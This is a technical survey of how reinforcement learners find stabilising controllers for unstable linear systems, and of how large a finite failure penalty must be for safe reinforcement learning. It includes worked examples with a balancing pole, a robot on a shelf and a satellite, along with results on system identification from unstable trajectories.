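*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) reports that an earlier analysis by Zhao and colleagues required a number of rollouts proportional to n²m, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a system with n state variables and m actions. The 2025 paper reduces this to ℓ²m, where ℓ is the number of unstable modes, which are patterns of motion that grow when no control is applied. With 100 state variables and 3 unstable modes, the factor multiplying m falls from 10,000 to 9.

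Their learner first estimates which combinations of state variables grow regardless of what the rest of the system does. It then runs discount annealing with a controller that responds only to those combinations. The stable modes keep their eigenvalues, so stabilising the small unstable part stabilises the whole system. To estimate the combinations, the learner needs data from an adjoint system, which has the transpose of A in place of A.

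### Partial measurements

Discounting still makes the cost finite when the controller receives measurements of only part of the state, but improving the controller becomes harder. Zhang and colleagues study controllers of the form u = -Ky, where y = Cx is the current measurement. As with LQG, gradient domination fails, so the learner has no guarantee of getting close to the lowest cost and stops when the gradient is small.

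That may happen at a controller with a high cost, and then γ can rise only slightly. The proof that γ reaches 1 assumes that a stabilising controller of this form exists, and that the costs of all points with a small gradient have a common upper bound. Zhang and colleagues show that this bound exists for one narrow class of systems. The method also stabilised their cart-pole example, which is outside that class. The learner also needs upper bounds on the uncontrolled spectral radius and on the sizes of B and C, and it compares pairs of trials from the same starting state.

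*Output-Feedback Stabilizing Policy Iteration for Convergence Assurance of Unknown Discrete-Time Systems* (Li and Dong, 2025) applies the same idea to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a controller and computing a better one. The method scales the unknown system down until it is stable, then restores it step by step, using only recorded actions and measurements. The evidence is weaker when measurements are noisy. Fallah and colleagues start their LQG method with discount annealing, which they describe as a heuristic and offer no guarantee for. It worked in a simulation of a system with four state variables and a spectral radius of 1.5 without control.

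### One controller for many systems

Domain randomisation addresses the lack of a safety margin by training the controller on many simulated versions of the machine, with different masses or lengths. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) minimises the average LQR cost over all the versions. If a controller destabilises any appreciable share of them, the average is infinite.

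Suppose the growth factor in the worked example is equally likely to be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. The gain of 2.27 fails whenever the factor is above 3.27, which is 23% of the time, so its average cost is infinite. The gain of 2.70 stabilises the system for every factor in this range. Here an infinite cost does enforce a safety margin, and the margin is as wide as the range of systems the designer includes.

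However, the learner trains on only a sample of the versions. If a controller fails on 1% of them and the learner draws eight, there is a 92% chance that the controller fails on none of the eight, so the average cost over the sample is finite. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) use one fixed sample and prove that discount annealing ends with a controller that stabilises every system in it, provided the starting γ is small enough for all of them. Nguyen-Le and Matni draw a new sample at every gradient step, so a rare failure has many chances to appear. Their method must start from a controller that stabilises every possible version, which they also find by discount annealing.

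Nguyen-Le and Matni's proof also requires the versions to be extremely similar. For growth factors near 3 in the worked example, the condition would allow a spread of only about 10⁻¹¹. They call their conditions "very restrictive", but the method worked far outside such limits in their test, a linearised cart and pole with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Over 1,000 runs with eight systems per step, drawing new systems produced controllers with lower and less variable costs than using a fixed sample, but took 40.5 seconds per run instead of 33.1.

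### Short horizons with a terminal cost

Fixed-length trials also keep the cost finite, but when they are short, an unstable controller can have a lower cost than a stable one, as in the 20-step cooling trials. Adding a terminal cost, which depends on the state in which the trial ends, can correct this. *Revisiting LQR Control from the Perspective of Receding-Horizon Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a method that works backwards from the end of the trial. The learner finds the best gain for the last step alone and freezes it, then adds the step before it and finds the best gain for that step, repeating this until it reaches the first step. The gain for the first step becomes the controller.

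In the worked example, if P is the weight on the final squared error, the best gain for the last step is 3P/(1 + P). With P = 10 this is 2.73, which stabilises the system. With no terminal cost, the gains for horizons of one, two and three steps are 0, 1.5 and 2.54, and only the last stabilises the system. Each further step reduces the error in the gain to about 9% of its previous value. In general, the horizon needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

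Each gain is the best response to imperfect later ones, so errors can accumulate. Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability*, found a calculation mistake in the 2023 analysis. The mistake had hidden that the accumulated error in that analysis grows exponentially with the horizon. By measuring distances between cost matrices differently, they prove that the growth is only linear.

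Their own method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error in the gains. It does not need pairs of trials from the same starting state. Near the optimum, the excess cost is proportional to the square of the gain error, so the rate matches the one they had proved for learners that start with a stabilising controller. The theorem on horizon length assumes a terminal weight at least as large as the optimal cost matrix. The learner does not know that matrix, so in practice the designer must set the weight generously high.

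Unlike discount annealing, this approach does not change the discount factor, which matters if the factor is part of the problem rather than the designer's choice.

### Taking the logarithm of the cost

Even a finite cost may be too large to work with. Over 20 steps of the worked example, the cost of doing nothing is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and its slope is about -1.9 × 10¹⁹. Changing the gain by 0.1 in one gradient step requires a step size of about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which would barely change the gain near the optimum. The logarithm of the cost is about 42 and its slope is about -12.6, so a step size of 0.008 is enough for the same change.

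Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Convergence for Unstable Reinforcement Learning Problems by Logarithmic Mapping*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this on a linear system with an uncontrolled spectral radius of 5. They looked for the largest step size that did not make the search break down:

| Method | Largest workable step size | Result |
|---|---|---|
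| Plain cost, random start | 10⁻¹⁴ | step too small to be practical |
| Plain cost after preparation | 10⁻⁸ | progress stalled as the system became stable |
| Fixed discount factor of 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | failed |
| Logarithm of the cost after preparation | 10⁻² | quickly approached the optimum |

The preparation took 300 trials, in which the learner ignored the cost and reduced an estimate of the spectral radius. The authors say the fixed discount failed because it ignores long-term growth. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds, and their theory assumes a strong form of convexity that they acknowledge many unstable problems lack.

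Taking the logarithm of the expected cost does not change the ranking of controllers, so it would not have helped in the 20-step cooling trials. A learner that averages the logarithms of the costs of separate trials, as theirs does, gives less weight to the worst trials and may rank controllers differently.

When time is unlimited, an unstable controller can have an infinite cost, and taking the logarithm leaves it infinite. An alternative is to score the average logarithm of the state's growth per step, which is finite even for unstable controllers and negative when the state shrinks in the long run. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control* (2026) studies this objective for a system in which the effect of the action varies at random. The objective is difficult to optimise because some steps happen to bring the state almost exactly to zero, where the logarithm goes to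 minus infinity. At the best gain, the natural single-step estimate of the gradient has infinite variance, and standard convergence proofs do not apply.

### Finite costs and unsafe trials

None of these changes to the cost makes the machine itself more stable. In the first round of the worked example, doing nothing has a discounted cost of 10, and the learner needs 44 steps of data to account for 99% of that cost. By the last of those steps, the real error is about 3 × 10²⁰ times its starting size, even though the discount makes its contribution to the calculated cost small.

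A physical machine would hit a limit long before that. Suppose x is the lean of a pole in degrees, starting at 0.01°, and the trial ends at 12°. The pole passes the limit at step 7, when the learner has collected only about half of the discounted cost. A lower starting γ shortens the first trials. At γ = 0.01, the first two steps account for 99% of the discounted cost of doing nothing, and the error only triples between them. The trials become longer again as γ rises, unless the learner raises it in small increments.

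The backward method is gentler on the machine at first because its earliest trials last a single step. A trial with zero gain triples the error once and then ends. But the method needs many such trials, each from a new random starting state, so a person or a mechanism has to reset the machine each time.

Without resets, the error carries over from one controller to the next. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) studies this case and includes tests on Recht's three heat sources. It measures the cost of exploration as the total cost incurred until the learner has a stabilising controller, plus the future cost of bringing the system back from wherever exploration left it. This total can grow exponentially with time, so the paper reports its logarithm.

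On hardware, engineers therefore need a separate limit that stops a trial before the machine is damaged. A stopped trial has no complete discounted cost, so the designer must again choose what cost to assign it.

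## Theory: how large a finite penalty has to be

If the penalty for a stopped trial is too small, a controller that lets the machine fail may score better than one that keeps it running. For systems without randomness, theorists have worked out how large the penalty must be to prevent this. The required size depends on how long failure takes, how heavily the learner discounts the future, and what rewards it can collect before failing.

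### States from which failure is still avoidable

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that the machine must never enter, such as a pole leaning more than 12°. The viability kernel contains the states from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. In a state outside both sets, the machine has not failed yet, but no controller can prevent it from failing eventually.

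Without control, the pole's lean grows by 20% per step. If the motor can change the lean by at most 1° per step, a full push at 5° exactly cancels the growth, because 1.2 × 5 - 1 = 5. The viability kernel therefore contains every lean up to 5°, although failure comes only at 12°. From 6°, full pushes only delay the fall, and the pole passes 12° after 11 steps.

A designer usually knows the failure set but not the viability kernel, which depends on the dynamics. The penalty therefore has to apply to the failure set, but it must deter the learner from leaving the kernel, which may happen many steps before failure.

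### The penalty threshold

Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty p once, when the machine enters the failure set, and give it no reward afterwards. The value of a state is the highest total discounted reward that any controller can obtain from it, including the penalty. A failure t steps ahead reduces a controller's total by γ^t p.

Their condition for safety compares leaving the kernel with staying in it:

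r_leave + γ × (highest value outside the kernel) < r_stay + γ × (lowest value inside the kernel)

Here r_leave is the highest reward for any action that starts or ends outside the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. The value inside the kernel is based only on controllers that never fail.

This condition is enough because, for any controller that leaves the kernel at some step, another can copy it up to that step and then act safely. Both collect the same rewards until they diverge, and the condition guarantees that the safe one does better from then on. A controller that leaves the kernel therefore cannot be optimal.

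Raising the penalty lowers the left side of the condition and leaves the right side alone, so a large enough penalty always satisfies it, provided that failure follows within a limited time of leaving the kernel. If that time is at most T steps, every penalty above the following threshold is sufficient:

p* = [ R_out (1 - γ^(T+1))/(1 - γ) + (r_leave - r_stay)/γ - V_min ] / γ^T

The terms have these roles:

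- R_out is the highest reward for a step outside the kernel. The fraction beside it adds up the most that a doomed machine can earn before it fails.
- (r_leave - r_stay)/γ covers any immediate gain from the action that leaves the kernel.
- V_min is the lowest value inside the kernel. If safe operation is expensive, V_min is negative and the threshold rises.
- Dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps late.

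Above the threshold, every optimal controller is safe and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this, because an optimal controller never incurs it. If the machine can recover after a failure and keep earning rewards, the threshold is higher but still finite.

### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work out one example in continuous time, where a reward t time units ahead counts exp(-t/τ) times as much as an immediate one. A larger τ gives later rewards more weight. A robot drives at speed v on a shelf of length L. Its reward is -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest with a reward of zero. If it drives off the near end, its reward is +1 per unit of time while it falls, and it receives a penalty of p when it hits the ground. The rewards are chosen so that the robot would drive off the near end if there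 were no penalty.

With L = 1 and v = 0.2, crossing the whole shelf takes 5 time units. At τ = 1, the discounted cost of crossing is 1 - exp(-5), or about 0.99. A fall lasting 1 time unit earns about 0.63 and incurs a penalty discounted to about 0.37p. A robot at the near edge therefore prefers to cross if

-0.99 > 0.63 - 0.37p

which requires p to be above about 4.4. In general, the threshold is

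p* = τ (2 - exp(-L/(vτ))) exp(T/τ) - τ

where T is the duration of the fall.

| τ | Threshold if the fall takes 1 time unit | Threshold if the fall takes 5 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 4.4 | 295 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 13 |
| No discounting | 6 | 10 |

In the last row, crossing gives a total reward of −5 and falling gives 1 or 5 before the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 6 or 10. When τ = 1 and the fall lasts 5 time units, most of the required penalty of 295 therefore only makes up for discounting.

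A longer time horizon can raise the threshold as well as lower it. For the short fall, the threshold rises from 4.4 to 5.4 as τ goes from 1 to 10, because the robot then accounts for the whole cost of crossing the shelf.

Detecting failure earlier helps much more than adjusting τ. If a sensor at the edge ended the trial and applied the penalty as soon as the robot left the shelf, the threshold at τ = 1 would be about 1, however long the fall would have lasted. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two states when it inevitably leads to the later one.

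### How the other rewards change the threshold

The perverse rewards of the shelf have realistic counterparts. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet. It fails if it comes too close and crashes, or drifts out of radio range. The task is to hold a target distance. They represented the satellite's distance and radial speed on a grid, computed the values numerically with a discount factor of 0.6, and looked for the smallest sufficient penalty under several rewards:

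| Reward per step | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any above 0 |
| 1 when at rest at the target distance, 0 otherwise | any above 0 |
| 1 when within one unit of the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| -1 at radial speeds of 2 or more, and -u² for a thrust of u | 136 |

A satellite can hold the target distance only if it survives, so a reward for being at rest there never favours failure. The reward for being near the target at any speed can favour failure, because it also goes to a satellite that is passing through too fast to be saved. The penalties for speed and thrust can too, because a safe satellite may have to incur them to stay safe, while a failed one incurs no more. Heavy discounting increases the failure penalty needed, by two thirds for each additional step before failure at γ = 0.6.

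Adding reward inside the viability kernel or subtracting it outside never raises the threshold. The default reward in *Cart Pole*, +1 for every step, is an example. If trials had no time limit, V_min would be 1/(1 - γ), which exceeds the return from any trial in which the pole falls. The formula would then give a threshold of -γ/(1 - γ), or -99 at γ = 0.99. No penalty would be necessary, and even a bonus of 98 for falling would not make falling optimal.

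Costs have the opposite effect. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, as with a capped LQR cost, and the trial ends at failure, so that failing prevents further costs. In the worst case, staying safe costs 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. If a machine that can no longer avoid failure can delay it for up to 10 steps at zero cost, the formula gives a penalty threshold of about 112. A designer who switches from rewards to costs but still ends the trial at failure may therefore need a large penalty where none was needed before.

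### Charging for every step after failure

Another option is to charge for failure repeatedly. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, treat a failed machine as stuck in its failed state, where it pays C at every later step. The total is C/(1 - γ), counted from the moment of failure. Their example of a doomed state is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. If failure follows within H steps of an unsafe action, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, it is enough that

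C > (r_max - r_min)/γ^H - r_max

The proof compares extremes. An unsafe action leads at best to H steps at the highest reward and then to C for ever, while a safe action leads at worst to the lowest reward for ever. With rewards from 0 to 1, the bound gives:

| Steps to failure | γ | Charge per step after failure | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 19 |
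| 100 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

For 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the threshold formula of Massiani and colleagues gives a single penalty of about 177, so the two bounds are nearly equal. Both use only the extreme rewards and the longest delay, so a particular machine may need a much smaller penalty.

A practical advantage of a repeated penalty is that adding a constant to every ordinary reward lowers the required C by the same amount, so the gap between the highest reward and the failed state stays the same. Switching from rewards to costs, which raised the required single penalty from 0 to 112, therefore causes no similar jump here.

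Calculating the bound requires H but not knowledge of which states are doomed, and a learner can estimate r_min and r_max during training. Thomas and colleagues built a learner that does this and also fits a model of the machine, which it uses to simulate 10 steps ahead. They extended the guarantee to imperfect models, provided the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The learner then scores each action by the worst state in the set. If some action still scores at least as high as receiving the lowest reward for ever, the highest-scoring action is safe. In their experiments they averaged over the predictions instead, because using the worst one made the learner too cautious.

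### Slow failures and inexact values

Both bounds assume that failure follows within a fixed time, and many standard models violate this assumption near the edge of the viability kernel. For the pole with the weak motor, the lean in excess of 5° grows by 20% per step. The pole takes 36 steps to fall from 5.01° and 49 from 5.001°, and every further tenfold reduction in the excess adds about 13 steps. The time to fall therefore has no upper limit, so neither formula gives a finite penalty.

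Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are unrealistic in extreme cases. In a common model of walking, a doomed robot can take infinitely many steps before it falls, but real robots and people don't. A computer simulation with a finite grid of states also has a maximum time to failure. These points justify the assumption for many machines, but the designer still needs a value for T, and the penalty depends exponentially on it.

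The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the exact value of every state. In practice, a neural network usually estimates the values, and adjusting its estimate for one state changes its estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty would be enough.

In the shelf example, even a very small error can matter. With a fall of 5 time units, τ = 1 and a penalty of 300, just above the threshold, the value is about -0.99 at the edge of the shelf, about -1.03 just beyond it, and almost -300 just above the ground. A network trained on the whole range must resolve a difference of 0.035 at the edge, about 0.01% of that range. A larger penalty widens both the difference and the range, so the required accuracy never becomes looser than about 0.7% of the range. Applying the penalty earlier, at the edge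 of the shelf, would remove the difficulty by making the range far smaller.

Deliberate randomness is another gap between the theorem and practice. Many learning programs receive a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, and the temperature α sets its size. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus the optimal controller gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. With two actions, if the unsafe one is worth 10 less, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(10/α)), which is about 0.005% at α = 1 but 12% at α = 5. A large enough penalty can make this probability as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most probable action in each viable state is always safe. An engineer can therefore train with randomness and then run only the most probable action, but the penalty has to grow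 with the temperature.

The randomness also provides a safety margin that a penalty alone does not. Fewer actions are safe near the edge of the viability kernel, so a controller trained to keep more actions available stays further inside. *Viability of Future Actions* shows this with a simulated pendulum whose reward rose as its lean approached 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Leaning more than 90° counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. Controllers trained at low temperatures leaned closer to the edge of the kernel, where a small disturbance is enough to cause failure. Those trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances.

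### Allowing a small risk

So far the aim has been to avoid failure altogether. A designer may instead accept a small risk in return for better performance, and a fixed penalty is poorly suited to this. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a system can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01. If the controller takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1. With a penalty p, its score is

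0.1 θ (1 - 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which always fails. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, which never takes the permitted risk. At p = 10 every θ scores zero, so the desired controller is optimal, but so are the reckless and overcautious ones, and the learner cannot use the score to choose among them.

This does not contradict the standard duality theorem for such problems, which guarantees a penalty at which at least one optimal controller, but not necessarily all, respects the risk limit. The difficulty does not arise when the permitted risk is zero, because a penalty above the threshold makes every failing controller strictly worse.

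The designer can avoid the tie by charging only for risk above the limit. In the example, the score becomes

0.1 θ - κ max(0, 0.1 θ - 0.01)

and any κ above 1 makes θ = 0.1 the only best choice. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that penalties of this form give exactly the right answer above a finite threshold, if the reward is a concave function of the controller's parameters and the risk a convex one. The sharp corner at the limit is essential. If the designer squares the excess, the best risk in the example is 0.01 + 1/(2κ), which is twice the limit at κ = 50 and reaches the limit only as κ tends to infinity. *CSPO* (2026) makes the same point about smooth penalties in general, and adds that the large coefficients they require can make gradient estimates noisier.

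Penalties that grow with the distance from the permitted region have a similar weakness, since going slightly outside it incurs only a small penalty. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) uses such a penalty in continuous time and notes that the system may still leave the region at any finite weight.

Penalising excess risk also requires more information. The learner cannot tell from a single failure whether the controller's overall risk is 0.5% or 50%, so it has to estimate the risk from many trials before it can calculate the penalty. The designer therefore cannot set the penalty in advance as a fixed number that applies whenever the machine crashes.

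### When every controller might fail

No controller can rule out failure if random disturbances to the machine are strong enough. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to random disturbances if some states remain safe whatever the disturbance. If no states do, they consider their definition of safety unsuitable and expect penalties to harm performance.

An infinite penalty cannot rank controllers that all have some chance of failing. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a controller with a one in a million chance of failing gets the same expected score, minus infinity, as one with an even chance.

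Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, illustrate this problem in planning with an expedition to Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. If the penalty for death is infinite, every plan has infinite expected cost, so they rank plans by probability of success and use expected cost only to choose among those with the highest probability. They use a finite penalty for cases like missing a concert, which costs no more than the ticket. A traveller may reasonably accept some risk of missing it to avoid hiring a private jet. They also show that a high enough finite penalty leads to an optimal plan for the Everest problem.

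The penalty needed depends on how close the controllers' failure risks are. Suppose a careful controller costs 10 to run and fails once in a million trials, while another costs 5 and fails once in a thousand. The careful one has the lower expected cost if the penalty is above about 5,000. If the other controller fails only twice in a million trials, the penalty must exceed 5 million. Kolobov and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so there are finitely many fixed rules to compare. But the gain of a feedback controller can vary continuously, so there may always be another controller with a slightly lower cost and a very slightly higher risk. In that case, no finite penalty gives exactly the same ranking as putting safety first.

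Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their bound to random systems that runs into the same difficulty. They call an action unsafe if even the best later actions leave a risk of at least ε, and assume that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of their requirements is then

C > ( r_max (1 - qγ^H) - (1 - ε) r_min ) / ( qγ^H - ε )

which makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than ε. Suppose that every action either has a risk below 1% or brings at least an even chance of failure within 10 steps. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a charge of about 1.24 per step is sufficient, compared with 0.11 for the system without randomness. But if some action has a risk of exactly ε, then q cannot exceed ε, and no charge meets the requirement. The method therefore needs a clear gap between safe and dangerous actions.

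*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) also defines a safe controller as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, and its learner estimates the necessary penalty during training.

LQR with Gaussian noise avoids the problem, even though its cost can be infinite and its noise has no upper limit. Let the noise on the pole have a standard deviation of 3° per step, give the motor unlimited force, and suppose that the pole can swing past 12° and return. With both cost weights equal to 1, the long-run results are:

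| Gain k | Share of time above 12° | LQR cost per step | Cost with an infinite penalty above 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unstable) | rises towards 100% | infinite | infinite |
| 0.3 | 8% | 52 | infinite |
| 0.79 (best for LQR) | 0.03% | 17.6 | infinite |

Every gain eventually lets the lean exceed 12°, so an infinite penalty at that limit gives all gains the same score. In LQR, a lean of 12° adds only 144 to the cost for that step, plus the cost of the correction. The LQR cost becomes infinite only if the lean grows without bound, which depends on the gain and not on chance, so an infinite cost still identifies a destabilising gain. An infinite penalty loses this advantage when the designer applies it to a fixed lean limit instead of to instability, as most real machines require.

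### Letting the penalty tend to infinity

An infinite penalty can still serve as a mathematical limit. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in training a small language model to solve mathematics problems in the manner of a larger one, the teacher. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1. The text must also remain plausible to the teacher. Each token has a cost, the negative logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it, and the average cost so far must stay below a limit d at every point in the text. With d = ln 2, or about 0.69, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the tokens so far must be at least one half.

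Once the average has exceeded the limit, later tokens cannot undo the violation, so violating texts form a failure set that the student cannot leave. The student then receives -n instead of its ordinary reward. A penalty on the total cost could not enforce the same rule. Suppose the limit is 1, one answer has token costs of 1 and 1, and another has costs of 2 and 0. Only the second breaks the limit, at its first token, but both answers total 2, so with a penalty on the total the student would choose whichever answer had the higher ordinary reward.

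Zimmer and colleagues prove that the best achievable score converges as n tends to infinity. If the limiting problem has an optimal policy with a finite score, that policy stays within the limit d with probability one, because any chance of a violation would make its score minus infinity. The result therefore assumes that some policy can stay within d with probability one. If d is too strict, every policy scores minus infinity, as every plan did on Everest. They call the assumption mild and suggest choosing d from the costs of correct answers by a model trained to imitate the teacher.

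The assumption is mild for an idealised policy that can choose any text, because it only requires each problem to have at least one acceptable answer. But an ordinary language model gives every token a nonzero probability. If any text can break the limit, the model has some chance of producing it, and its score tends to minus infinity as the penalty grows. The theorem therefore describes an ideal policy that the trained network can only approach.

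Training used n = 20, far more than an exact optimum would need. An acceptable answer scores at least 0 and a violation forfeits the only reward, so any positive n makes every violating answer worse than every acceptable one. The larger value matters because the network is inexact and has to learn from samples.

Zimmer and colleagues report that the student satisfied the limit almost 100% of the time in training and about 80% of the time on test problems. When they set the limit at ln 2 in both training and testing, 87%, 63% and 60% of test answers were within it in the three mathematics experiments. A penalty 20 times the highest reward thus almost eliminated violations on the training problems, but not on new ones.

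## Theory: what a learner can find out from failures

A penalty above the threshold makes failure a bad choice for a learner that already has the value of every state. A learner that is still searching also needs information about what to change after a controller fails. An infinite score records only that the controller failed and omits the trajectory, which shows how fast and in which direction the state grew, and how far the controller was from stabilising the machine.

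### Two failures that contain a solution

With a = 1.2, b = 1 and no noise, the gains 0.1 and 2.5 both let the pole fall. Suppose the learner knows only that the stable gains form a range 2 wide, somewhere between -100 and 100. If every failed trial returns only infinity, the learner has to try gains spaced just under 2 apart, which may take about 100 trials.

If it keeps the trajectories, two failed trials are enough. Dividing each lean by the one before gives the closed-loop factor, which is 1.1 at the smaller gain and -1.3 at the larger. Therefore

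a - 0.1b = 1.1 and a - 2.5b = -1.3

which gives b = 1 and a = 1.2. Every gain between 0.2 and 2.2 must then stabilise the pole, although the learner has not tried any of them.

A reward for each step survived keeps part of this information, because the learner can infer the size of the closed-loop factor, but not its sign, from the length of the trial.

### How growth improves the estimate

With noise, the learner has to estimate the factor statistically. A simple example is the system without control x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), which starts at zero and has noise w(t) of variance 1. The least-squares estimate of a is the value that best predicts each state from the one before. Its error is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum of the squared states. Larger states reduce the error because they stand out more clearly against the noise.

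In a stable system the states stay small, so accuracy improves slowly as the run gets longer. Tsiamis and colleagues give the long-run variance of the estimate as (1 - a²)/T after T steps. In an unstable system the last few states dominate the sum, and accuracy improves exponentially. The table gives approximate values.

| Steps | Error for a = 0.5 | Error for a = 1.5 | Typical state for a = 1.5 |
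|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.022 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.0004 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.000007 | 170,000 |

(The errors are standard deviations for a = 0.5 and medians for a = 1.5.)

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Without Mixing* that this pattern holds generally for systems with one state variable. The error shrinks as 1/√T when the system is clearly stable, as 1/T when a is close to 1, and as 1/|a|^T when the system is unstable. Earlier analyses had suggested that systems close to instability are harder to estimate. Those analyses relied on the influence of past states fading quickly, so that measurements far apart in time are almost independent, but in an unstable system this influence does not fade.

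The growth in the state that makes the estimate accurate also damages the machine. For a = 1.5, the error multiplied by the typical size of the state is about 1.1 in every row of the table, so reducing the error tenfold requires a state ten times as large.

A learner that only has to find a stabilising controller seldom needs such accuracy. Suppose the action has a known effect of b = 1 and the trial stops as soon as x passes 12, typically after about eight steps. By then the learner's estimate of a is accurate to within about 0.1. Setting the gain equal to this estimate leaves a closed-loop factor of about 0.1 or less, far inside the stable range. The stable system with a = 0.5 would need about 75 steps for the same accuracy. Stopping a trial early therefore preserves most of the useful information, provided the learner keeps the trajectory rather than replacing it with a penalty.

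### When unstable data mislead

Unstable runs of fixed length occasionally give very poor estimates. For a = 1.5, one run in a hundred has an error more than 60 times the median. With normally distributed errors, the ratio would be about 4. The poor estimates occur when the noise in the first few steps almost cancels, so that the state stays small for much longer than usual. Sarkar and Rakhlin (2018), in *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, prove that no better analysis of least squares can rule out these rare large errors. The error exceeded in a fraction δ of runs is nearly proportional to 1/δ. Ending each run when the state reaches a fixed size, instead of at a fixed time, avoids most of the problem because every run then contains some large states.

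A more serious problem can arise with several state variables. Sarkar and Rakhlin simulated two variables that each grow by 10% per step and do not affect each other, so A is 1.1 times the identity matrix. The estimated effect of one variable on the other should have been zero, but after 1,000 steps it clustered around 0.55 and -0.55 over repeated runs, and longer runs do not reduce this error.

This happens because both variables grow at the same rate. The early noise fixes the ratio between them, say 2 to 1, and from then on the second is almost exactly half the first. The state is enormous compared with the noise, but it keeps pointing in almost the same direction, so a learner cannot tell from the data whether the first variable grew by itself or because of the second. When Sarkar and Rakhlin made the second variable feed into the first, with a coefficient of 1, least squares recovered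 the matrix.

*Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) proves that least squares works with high probability except in a pathological case of measure zero, which a randomly drawn matrix would almost never fall into. But engineered systems are not drawn at random, and Recht's three heat sources would fall into this case if they did not warm one another, because all three temperatures would grow by exactly 1% per step.

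Growth also gives a learner little information about the parts of a machine that do not grow. For a system with both stable and unstable parts, Sarkar and Rakhlin's bound on the overall error shrinks only at the slow rate of the stable parts. On a real machine, the linear model holds only near the target, so the physics at very large states may differ from the physics of the small errors that the controller must later correct.

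### Why fixed feedback hides the effect of the action

A trajectory recorded under one fixed controller reveals A - BK but not A and B separately. Suppose a trial with gain 0.1 shows a closed-loop factor of 1.1. This fits the pole, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, but it fits a system with a = 1 and b = -1 equally well, because 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The gain must be raised to between 0.2 and 2.2 to stabilise the first system, and lowered to between -2 and 0 to stabilise the second, so no fixed gain stabilises both.

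*On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2022) gives the general condition for determining A and B from noise-free data. For a system with N state variables and p actions, the recorded states and actions form a table with one row for each variable and one column for each time step. The data determine A and B if and only if the table has rank N + p, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. If u = -Kx throughout, every action row is a linear combination of state rows, so the rank is at most N, however long the trial lasts.

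Adding random noise to the action breaks this dependence, but the noise stays the same size while the state grows, so the growth does not help the learner estimate b. If the noise has variance 1, then after 20 steps of rapid growth the learner may know a - bk to several decimal places but b only to within about 0.2. Switching to another gain partway through works better because the change in the action is then proportional to the state. The two failed trials of the pole had the same effect because they used different gains.

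When several systems fit the data, the learner can also look for one controller that stabilises all of them. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (2026) concerns this task and controllers that, unlike a fixed gain, have internal memory.

### Stabilising without a complete model

A learner may be able to stabilise a system before it has identified A and B. Suppose the pole leans by 1°, the motor applies an action of -1, and the next lean is 0.2°. Many pairs of a and b fit this observation, but they all satisfy a - b = 0.2. A gain of 1 therefore gives a closed-loop factor of 0.2, whichever pair is correct.

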